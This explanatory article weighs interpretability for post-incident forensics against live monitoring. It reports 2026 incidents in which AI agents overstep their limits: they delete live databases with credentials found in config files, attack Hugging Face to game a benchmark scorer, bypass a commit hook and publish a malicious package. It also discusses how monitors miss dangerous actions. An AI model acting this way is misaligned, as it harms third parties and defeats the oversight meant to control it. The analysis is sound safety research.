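# Interpretability for Post-Incident Forensics and for Live Monitoring: Which Is More Valuable?

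## What does it mean to use interpretability after an incident or during operation?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model between the text that goes in and the text that comes out. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of billions of numbers that a training process has set, and no engineer can look at them and see why the model gave one answer instead of another. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, draws the contrast with ordinary software, which does what it does because a person programmed it to. (Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models.)

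Interpretability tools have two practical uses once a model is in use. In post-incident forensics, investigators examine a model that has already done something harmful to learn what it did, why, and what would prevent a repeat. In live monitoring, a detector scores the model's activity while it runs, early enough to block or interrupt it. A developer with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

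### One failure, five stages

Suppose a small firm sells booking software to hotels. A developer there asks a coding agent, a language model that can run commands on the firm's computers, to remove duplicate entries from a test copy of the customer database. The agent's login fails, so it connects with another password it finds in a configuration file and runs a delete command. That password is for the live database, and the command deletes 40,000 customer records.

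The firm is invented, but similar failures have happened. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case like the password search, in which an agent hit a login error and began looking through configuration files for other credentials.

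Detection is the first stage. A live monitor can act in the short interval between the agent writing the delete command and the computer running it. An offline monitor, which reviews records after the activity finishes, might find the command that night. Without either monitor, the firm learns of the deletion when a hotel reports that its guest list is missing.

Containment limits the damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which the company built for its own test environments after Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. When the monitor flags an attempt to escape, it blocks the tool call (the command an agent sends to another program), ends the task and alerts a human. In the invented case, a block at that moment would save every record. A minute later, containment would mean revoking the password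 and restoring the records from a backup, if one exists.

An investigator then diagnoses the cause. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and any of them could explain the deletion, so the empty table alone doesn't show which one applies. The agent may have mistaken the live database for the test copy. It may have recognized that the database was live but deleted it anyway because that was the quickest way to finish the job. It may have followed malicious instructions planted in a file it read. Or it may have pursued a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice when it wrote the list.

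The right repair depends partly on the answer. Clearer labels would help if the agent mixed things up, but not if it ignores labels. Some repairs, such as taking away the agent's password, work whatever the diagnosis. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reported that after a Claude Code agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club in March 2026, the founder, Alexey Grigorev, took preventive measures, none of which involved changing the agent.

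The last stage is to check that the repair worked. Amodei compares it to medicine, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. The booking firm would put the repaired agent in the same situation many times and count deletions. This check can mislead if the agent behaves differently in a simulation than in real use. When Anthropic rebuilt one of its 2026 incidents as a simulation to test newer models, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

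A live monitor detects and contains incidents. Investigators diagnose them, and the diagnosis affects the repair and the final check. Investigators can also replay an old transcript through a new monitor to see whether that monitor would have raised an alert.

### What the tools read

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces any output. If one layer of the model computes *d* numbers per token, a text of *n* tokens yields a *d* × *n* table of numbers at that layer, with similar tables at the other layers. In the deletion incident, the model computed activations for every token of the developer's request, the configuration file and the delete command. It also computed them for the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers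 or acts. The agent may write there that the database is a test copy while some pattern in the activations marks it as live. Interpretability is useful here only if it can find such differences, which the text does not show.

An activation probe is a small classifier trained to detect a single named property from a model's activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They collected prompts labeled harmful or harmless, recorded the model's activations at a middle layer for each prompt, and fitted a classifier that turns those activations into one score. They then used separate data to choose the score above which the probe raises an alarm, weighing false alarms against misses. Running the probe takes very little extra compute because the model computes the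 activations anyway. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

Other tools give open-ended descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns an activation into ordinary sentences. Applied to the token where the agent names the database, an NLA might produce a sentence about real customers and a live system, even if nobody had specified either in advance. It might also produce nonsense. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes instead of trusting single claims, and try to confirm them by other methods.

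The case for using probes for alarms and descriptions for diagnosis rests on a distinction that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) draw in *Position* between two uses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE splits an activation into a small number of active features that people can try to label. Users may want to know whether a concept they named beforehand is present, or they may hope to discover concepts they haven't named. Peng and colleagues cite a comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks of the first kind, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on SAE features did no better on these tasks than classifiers built directly on activations, while the better results for SAEs come from discovery.

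An alarm detects a concept chosen in advance. For example, someone has decided that unauthorized deletion is bad, and the monitor must return a yes or a no before the command runs. An NLA would be a poor fit because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, and something would still have to read them and decide. Diagnosis often starts without a known concept. An investigator who trains a probe for "mistook the live database for a test copy" has already guessed the cause, and the probe won't reveal a different one, such as planted instructions. Probes can still help in diagnosis by testing one suspicion across a long transcript, and a concept found during diagnosis can become the target of the next live probe.

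### Deciding in advance, or afterwards

Whoever installs a live monitor has to choose its target, threshold and budget before a failure happens. The target is the property to detect, so a probe for cyberattacks may well not flag an agent that is deleting hotel guest records.

A monitor's threshold trades missed harmful cases against false alarms. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. For example, auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, uses a text monitor, which reads text rather than activations. This monitor is a second language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and blocks dangerous commands before they run. Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped and on 10,000 ordinary tool calls. A quick, cautious first pass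 missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check of whatever the first pass had flagged cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, a recall of 83%.

Precision is the share of a monitor's alarms that are correct, and it depends on how common the harm is. With recall *R*, false positive rate *F* and a share *p* of harmful actions,

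precision = *Rp* / (*Rp* + *F*(1 − *p*)).

If 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, a monitor with auto mode's final error rates catches about 8 of them and blocks about 40 harmless ones. Roughly five in six of its alarms are false, a precision of 17%. If 100 in 10,000 are dangerous, the same monitor's precision is 68%.

The budget covers time as well as money. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic. A probe can run in the path of generation, where it can stop the model before the next token but delays every token it checks. It can also run alongside generation, where it loses data when it falls behind. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. The probe missed about half the activations when it ran alongside, and cut generation to less than half its normal speed when the model had to wait for it.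 The operator must also decide beforehand whether to let a request through or stop it if the probe times out.

Khatri says one advantage of probes is that they can fire before a model has written anything harmful. That matters when the text itself is the harm, as with instructions for a weapon. It matters less for the deleted records, because a text monitor can read the whole delete command before a computer runs it.

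An investigator can put off nearly all of these decisions. A language model usually picks each next token partly at random, but its activations depend only on the tokens so far and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the tokens were saved, the investigator can run them through a frozen copy of the model and recover the activations from the day of the deletion, at any layer and any token, even though nobody stored them.

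After an incident, an investigator can use tools that didn't exist when the failure happened. In August 2026 Anthropic discovered that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. Anthropic still had that version and questioned it, so an investigator could also run NLAs on the January transcript, even though Anthropic didn't publish the method until May. An investigator can also spend hours on a single case, and a false lead wastes an afternoon but doesn't block a customer. This freedom is also a risk, because anyone who searches thousands of tokens with a flexible tool will find something that fits a theory they already favor.

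Recomputation is also possible only if the exact version of the model, its checkpoint, still exists and the investigator can access it. A firm that rents a closed model over the internet has the transcript but not the weights, so only the vendor can do the recomputation.

The full context must also be saved, including hidden instructions, tool outputs and the chain of thought. This is harder for long runs because agent software compacts the context when it fills up, replacing older material with a shorter version. Anthropic shows two compactions in a Claude Mythos 5 run of 1,881 actions. Its investigators paused the saved run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might rose from near zero to about 40% after the second compaction. An investigator who feeds in the complete log, instead of what the model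 had in its context at the point being studied, will recover activations that did not occur in the original run.

Even with everything saved, recomputed activations may differ slightly from the originals, because computers round and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. Khatri treats activations from two serving programs as matching if they agree to within one part in a thousand. Differences of that size could move a probe score across its threshold if it was already very close, but they are unlikely to affect a pattern that runs through hundreds of tokens.

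### Better than what?

The booking firm has evidence that is easier to obtain than activations. The transcript shows the failed login, the password search and the command, and the chain of thought may contain a reason. Someone can also ask the agent why it acted, though the answer is only more generated text. The PocketOS agent produced a confession, which is quoted in the headline of Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Such a confession can be fluent and contrite without identifying the cause.

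Resampling is a stronger test. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of how models reason, describes regenerating a model's reasoning from a chosen point and comparing where the new versions lead. The firm's investigator could return to the moment before the delete command, add a line stating that the database is live, and run the agent a hundred times. A mix-up becomes the likely explanation if the agent nearly always stops, but explains little if it goes on deleting. Without using activations, the same study found that sentences about self-preservation in models' reasoning had little effect on their final decisions, although a person reading the transcript might well have blamed them.

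*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that the true cause of a model's behavior is usually unknown, so the study judges explanations by whether they help predict what the model does when someone edits the prompt. An explanation drawn from activations should have to pass the same kind of test.

A tool should therefore be judged by its uplift, which is how much better an investigator or monitor does with it than without it. An investigator without the tool would still have the transcript, the chain of thought and the ability to resample. Anthropic's investigators had all of these as well as NLAs, and wrote that they trust the chain of thought and follow-up answers most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

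A live interpretability monitor should be compared with a text monitor at the same false positive rate. Text monitors are already in wide use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes one that covers the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The overlap between what the two monitors catch matters as much as recall. Auto mode stopped about 43 of the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's test. A probe that flagged 45 would have higher recall, but if 42 of those were among the 43, it would add only three. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the text monitor had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it, so a probe that detects destructive commands would not help in those cases.

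## How is a model's misbehavior investigated after the fact?

The deletion of the hotel records has at least four possible explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the work of finding the true explanation model forensics. The name comes from human forensics, where an examiner uses fingerprints or ballistics to establish facts and others decide what to do about them. Most of the methods need only text and the ability to run the model again, not activations.

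### Misalignment or mistake

Suppose an AI company catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. The model may have been trying to speed up the software without realizing what the code was for. In that case, the post argues, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if the model meant to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company will need stronger and more expensive protection.

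The post calls a harmful action misalignment if the model knew the action violated the user's intent and went ahead anyway, and a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm. The booking agent made a mistake if it took the live database for the test copy. It was misaligned if it recognized the live database and deleted the records to get the job done, even if it wasn't trying to harm the hotels. In transcripts from its audits, Anthropic similarly asks whether a model that complied with a harmful request failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and proceeded.

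Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, makes the related argument that deception and confusion often look identical from outside but need different interventions. Young defines deception as a gap between an agent's true goals and its visible behavior, and confusion, or goal drift, as a gap between the goal people intended and the goal the agent has. These terms don't exactly match the post's, because an agent whose goal has drifted might pursue it openly while knowing that its user would object, and the post would count that as misalignment.

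It is also hard to say what a language model "knew". The post credits Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, with the point that a model may hold a belief at one token and not at another. One circuit might also drive an action while a different circuit represents a negative judgment of it. In the Claude break-ins of 2026, for example, Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that they were on the real internet, which is hard to classify as either knowing or not knowing. The post tries to avoid this problem by treating a motivation as any simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many situations. This definition makes motivations testable, but it leaves open what the model represented when it acted.

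### Changing one detail and running the model again

*Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the post, uses a two-step protocol. Investigators first read the chain of thought to collect possible explanations. Then they change something in the prompt or the environment, rerun the model many times, and compare the results with what each explanation predicts. If the behavior appears in a share *r*₀ of the original runs and a share *r*₁ of the edited runs, the difference *r*₁ − *r*₀ measures the edit's effect on how often the behavior occurs.

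Investigators need the chain of thought, or something like it, as a source of hypotheses, but they don't have to believe it. The post attributes to Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, the argument that even a perfect oracle for yes-or-no questions about a model's behavior would not be enough, because someone has to think of the right question. If future models reason less legibly, investigators will need another source of hypotheses, and an NLA is a candidate.

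In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson work through an example without using activations. They asked Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to improve an email pitching a startup to investors. The startup's documents included a legal review showing that its main client used the product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. In 65% of runs the model blew the whistle, for instance by adding its concerns to the email.

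The model cited legal duties, harm to investors, the company's reputation and human rights in its reasoning, often all at once. To see which of these mattered, Aditya and Gerson began by replacing the surveillance material with something mundane, and the whistleblowing stopped. Removing only the ethical content cut the rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several factors together. Ethics was not the motive the model cited most often, so an investigator who ranked the causes by counting stated reasons would have got the order wrong.

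Ethics didn't fully explain the model's disclosures either, because the rates followed the recipient's financial exposure. With the content held constant, the model disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board and 11% of emails to landlords. It told a reporter in 29% of runs and a regulator in 23%, although those two are arguably the people best placed to act on human rights abuses.

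Such experiments are easy to run but hard to run well. Aditya and Gerson found that changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had an effect only after they had removed several stronger motives. Someone testing one factor at a time would have ruled out the country. An edit can also fail to remove the thing it targets, or change something else by accident. For example, if the booking firm's investigator adds a line stating that the database is live, the line also hints that somebody is worried about the database. If the agent then stops deleting, either the fact or the hint could be the reason.

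An investigator also needs enough runs to detect a difference between versions. Detecting a fall from 65% to 35% takes about 40 runs of each version, with a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of catching a real one. By the same standard, detecting a fall from 13% to half that takes about 320 runs of each. Doing that many runs is cheap when each produces a short email, but expensive when each takes an agent days.

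For long transcripts, the post recommends resampling to decide where to look. The investigator restarts the run from its midpoint several times. If the bad action nearly always follows, the decisive moment probably came earlier, so the next restart is from the quarter point, and so on. Searching a run of 2,000 actions this way takes about 11 rounds. The search works best if there was a decisive moment. If the action became gradually more likely over hundreds of steps, the location it finds will mean little.

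AI can now do parts of this work without a person. *Would this change your answer?* describes a pipeline in which an AI investigator finds odd behavior in ordinary transcripts, runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case with 30 responses per prompt, and writes an explanation that a separate AI judge scores. The explanations are often compelling, but the study relies only on the measured outcomes of the experiments. *Model Incrimination*, which also lacks known correct answers, uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

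### Kimi K2 Thinking and the blocked commit

The post's most detailed case concerns Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. A user asks it to improve a software library's type checking, which looks for places where code confuses kinds of data, such as text and numbers. The model must install a hook that runs the type checker before every commit, the step that saves a change to the project's history. It must also commit a small marker file. But the library already contains many type errors, so the hook blocks the model's own commit.

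Kimi can fix all the errors, or it can violate the prompt by finding a way to push the commit through without fixing them. It chose a workaround in 13% of runs. In those runs, its reasoning often included the point that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes the claim that its own approach was more proper than the user's. This looks like rationalized laziness, but it could also come from an honest belief that the old errors were not Kimi's responsibility.

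If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should use fewer workarounds when there is less to fix. The investigators reduced the number of errors, and the workaround rate fell smoothly. Confusion could also explain this result, since a model might treat fixing three errors as part of the job and fixing three hundred as a separate project. So the investigators also described the situation to Kimi in the third person. A model that had misunderstood the task should sometimes have recommended leaving the errors alone, but Kimi never did.

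They then looked for signs that Kimi knew the developer would disapprove. They let Kimi choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would catch it. A model trying to hide a workaround should choose the narrow review more often after using one than after an honest fix. Kimi did not, and the post concludes that the laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment.

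The post is rightly cautious about that second finding. Kimi may have recognized the test, misunderstood the choice, or had some other reason not to cover up. A model can also know that something is wrong and not hide it, just as many drivers knowingly exceed the speed limit without trying to conceal it. The third-person answers count a little against Kimi, because they suggest that it could work out what the user wanted, at least when the effort wasn't its own. But they can't establish whether that understanding played any part when it chose the workaround.

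This question is about the model's internal state, and edits to the prompt test it only indirectly. Reading the activations at the point of decision would provide a different kind of evidence with different weaknesses, as *Model Incrimination*'s standard of independent experiments calls for. That reading would also need its own validation, because the model could represent the user's disapproval without the representation affecting its choice.

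The first finding may be enough to fix the problem. A confused model needs a clearer prompt, while a lazy one probably needs a check it can't skip or smaller tasks, since the workaround rate fell as the number of errors fell.

### Alarming behavior with ordinary causes

The post lists ten cases in which worrying behavior turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, models working on math problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, against their instructions, which looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the models were unsure whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The behavior disappeared when the instructions explicitly gave shutdown priority.

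In another case, testers planted false, defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model responded by fabricating results. It appeared to be deceiving users to protect the company. Anthropic's investigation found that the model had taken the planted text for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The model had been trained to ignore such attacks. Few people would have guessed this explanation at first, and even an accurate probe for deception would not have suggested it.

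The post collected the ten cases to show that investigators should check for benign causes, and they do show this, but they don't show how often investigators will find one. A few are benign only in a loose sense. In one, Claude Mythos Preview's drive to complete the task outweighed the risk, and it took aggressive actions that users would not have endorsed. If the model knew that users would object, this is misalignment by the post's definition, though not the kind that involves plotting against anyone.

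Innocence may be easier to demonstrate than bad intent. A confused model behaves well once someone clears up the confusion, and a single experiment can show this. Evidence of bad intent has to overcome reasonable skepticism, and the post predicts that a capable misaligned model will misbehave mainly when an innocent explanation is available.

### Records, snapshots and replays

Investigators can do none of this unless someone notices the incident and keeps the right records. The post starts with monitoring of the coding agents that AI companies use internally, and it recommends keeping false alarms rare because each investigation takes so much labor. If five in six alarms were false, as can happen with auto mode's monitor, most of that labor would go to harmless actions. A more precise live monitor would therefore save investigators time as well as spare users false alarms.

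An investigator needs at least the full transcript and a snapshot of the file system. The transcript contains only the files that the agent opened. When the investigator changes a detail and reruns the agent, it may do something new, such as open a settings file that it ignored the first time, and the investigator needs the snapshot to supply that file.

Live external services are harder to reproduce, because a snapshot of one computer doesn't include them. The booking firm can't rerun the incident against its real database, since the records are gone and the password no longer works. If the records were still there, the rerun might delete them again. Playing back the recorded responses works only while the agent repeats its original requests. But the experiment is meant to test whether the agent does something different, and the recording contains no responses to new requests. The post suggests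 that a second language model could make up plausible responses, but the agent might then notice that it is in a simulation, as the models did in Anthropic's rebuilt incident.

An investigator can recompute a model's activations for the original run without recreating the outside world. These activations cover only that run, so the investigator can use them to suggest a cause but not to test it. When nobody can replay the incident, they may be the only new evidence beyond the text.

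### The Hugging Face incident

The largest investigation of this kind so far followed an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

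The details come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought, many millions of tokens long. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth.

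The data improved over the visits. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. To check for gaps, the team drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that wrote each one. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of that activity because many had pieces missing. Agents had also altered some records, although the only cases METR found were small, obvious tests.

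Three people could not read all this in six days, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these AI analysts missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under an innocuous description, and the AI analyst failed to say explicitly that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lying by its AI analysts but was not confident that it would have caught any. METR thinks the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without them.

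The agents explained their motives unusually frankly in their chain of thought. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into by the intended route. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's cheating research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. By the post's definition this is misalignment and not a mistake, although the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers contributed to it. OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

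This evidence comes from reading, which is only half of the forensic method. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers had no access either. So the team couldn't run the obvious test of whether the impossible tasks were to blame, which was to give the same agents solvable tasks and count how many still cheated. Even with access to the model, a faithful replay would have had to recreate hundreds of agents reacting to one another and to a company's live servers.

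METR's two main sources were both text and included no activations. OpenAI's researchers could not have recomputed the model's activations either while it stayed locked. Activations might not have added much on the central question, because the agents had written that they knew the attack was out of bounds. The investigators' problem was that there was so much text to read and the AI analysts reading it were unreliable. If interpretability could have helped, it was arguably by checking whether those analysts were being honest.

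### What outside investigators should ask

In late July 2026, shortly before the work at OpenAI began, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate an AI system's behavior after an incident. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation closely follow it:

- Which models took part, and was the company already using them internally or only testing them?
- What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
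- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate, and how?

OpenAI asked for a seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed. The agreement left out three proposed topics: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behavior arose in training and what could be done about it.

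Investigators can answer most of the six questions from complete transcripts, the original prompts and conversations with staff. In practice, they also needed less obvious kinds of access. OpenAI's safety filters for cyberattacks at first interfered with the AI analysts, whose job was to read about a cyberattack, so the company had to provide access without the filters. It also raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. OpenAI placed more limits on what the team could publish. It could redact any non-public information, and it allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, while the private report had more than a hundred. METR acknowledges that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators affected some judgment calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

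The three omitted topics are the most relevant to repair, and investigating them requires more access. To look for a pattern, investigators need records from other runs and incidents. To find out whether agents would go further, investigators need a working copy of the model to test in altered situations. Tracing the behavior back through training would probably also require earlier checkpoints and the training data.

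## What did interpretability add to the investigation of the 2026 Claude incidents?

METR's team at OpenAI couldn't query the main model it was investigating, but Anthropic could query its own models when it investigated a set of break-ins by them the same summer. Its researchers read the transcripts, questioned the models, reran edited versions of the incidents and examined activations, so the methods' contributions can be compared.

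### Four break-ins found in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review two days later and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

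That first search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first pass searched the text of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed the text of those 9.2 million and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

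All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. The model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It read that an employee of the fictional company would regularly install a Python package that didn't exist yet, so it tried to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. It needed an email address to open an account, and took hundreds of actions trying to get a phone number, and cryptocurrency to pay for one, before it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. PyPI removed the package in less than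 an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them belonged to a security company and leaked the company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to get into its live database.

In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded user records and deleted an account. In another incident, an internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule. The model concluded that the internet it could reach was a replica and broke into a neighboring system. It stopped when it recognized a real company's name.

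The January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the abort command was broken. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the run it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment of this case, so nearly all the evidence concerns the other three incidents.

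### Two explanations, six weeks apart

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the test. The models arguably had good reason to think the real systems were simulated, since their instructions ruled out internet access. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, its newest, had stopped on its own.

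By August 31 Anthropic was citing motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm, in addition to the operational failure. The September assessment focused on two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, in which it keeps trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

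Anthropic still thinks that the incidents would not have happened without the misconfiguration, but it changed its explanation of why the models continued after seeing signs that they were on the real internet. The July account already included some of those signs. It quoted Mythos 5 reasoning that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be "NOT okay". The model then dismissed this concern, concluding, for example, that a system date in 2026 showed the environment was staged.

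One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident to separate copies of the model, without the preceding context, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its chain of thought during the incident, the model had clearly labeled incoming evidence as real in three cases, about 1% of actions. It had treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of cases and ignored the question in 27%.

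Part of this gap is justified. The original model had been told that it had no internet access, so it was reasonable for it to need more evidence to conclude otherwise. Anthropic also asked the copies directly, while the original model had to think of the question itself. But a reasonable assumption should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5's grew stronger. When Anthropic paused the run shortly after the model committed to the PyPI plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

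The model's answers also varied with factors unrelated to the evidence. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% when challenged, without any new information.

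The internal research model showed a milder version of the same bias. While it was testing whether the internet was real, it counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system in its chain of thought, while a separate copy of the model counted 66%. Unlike Mythos 5, it readily admitted the bias when asked.

### Editing the incidents and running them again

If a false belief had caused the PyPI attack, correcting that belief should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by editing the output before action 67, where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, to look more clearly like the real internet, and then resampling from that action. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

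Mythos 5 was still somewhat sensitive to whether the internet was real or simulated. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, it never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. It seems to have treated the internet as fake on thin evidence, and as real only when told so explicitly.

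Anthropic inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one more turn of its own activity, and 40% after three. Without the reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that the momentum of the model's own activity also affected how it interpreted evidence, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a warning in the opening instructions might have had little effect by the end.

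The experiments pointed to a different problem for Opus 4.7. It knew the company was real, and said so in 89% of its answers, but it assumed it had permission. Adding a registration record for an established business made no difference, and the model still acted against the site in about two-thirds of reruns. A banner on the site stating that access wasn't permitted cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. A developer could act on this result directly by making the model check for permission.

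Resampling also undermined the most reassuring fact in the July account, that the internal research model backed off after recognizing a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original outcome may have been luck. However, when the researchers gave the model an approved way to abandon a broken task, the model used that option every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

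The reruns in these experiments start partway through a transcript, so some of the bad behavior may be the model continuing what was already there. AI graders classified most of the outputs, and Anthropic's staff couldn't check them all. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as 90% against 40%, than in any single rate.

### How the two white-box tools work

To look for doubts that the models hadn't written down, Anthropic used two white-box tools, which examine a model's internals.

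One was the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a few paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, *R*, receives only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two,

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖².

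The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It tries out different descriptions, and training rewards those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more closely, on the reasoning that a description can help only if it carries information that was in the activation. The finished NLAs recover 60 to 80% of the variation among activations.

The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it in ordinary English, the researchers first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that a penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style, because it could otherwise drift into descriptions that the reconstructor can use but a person can't understand.

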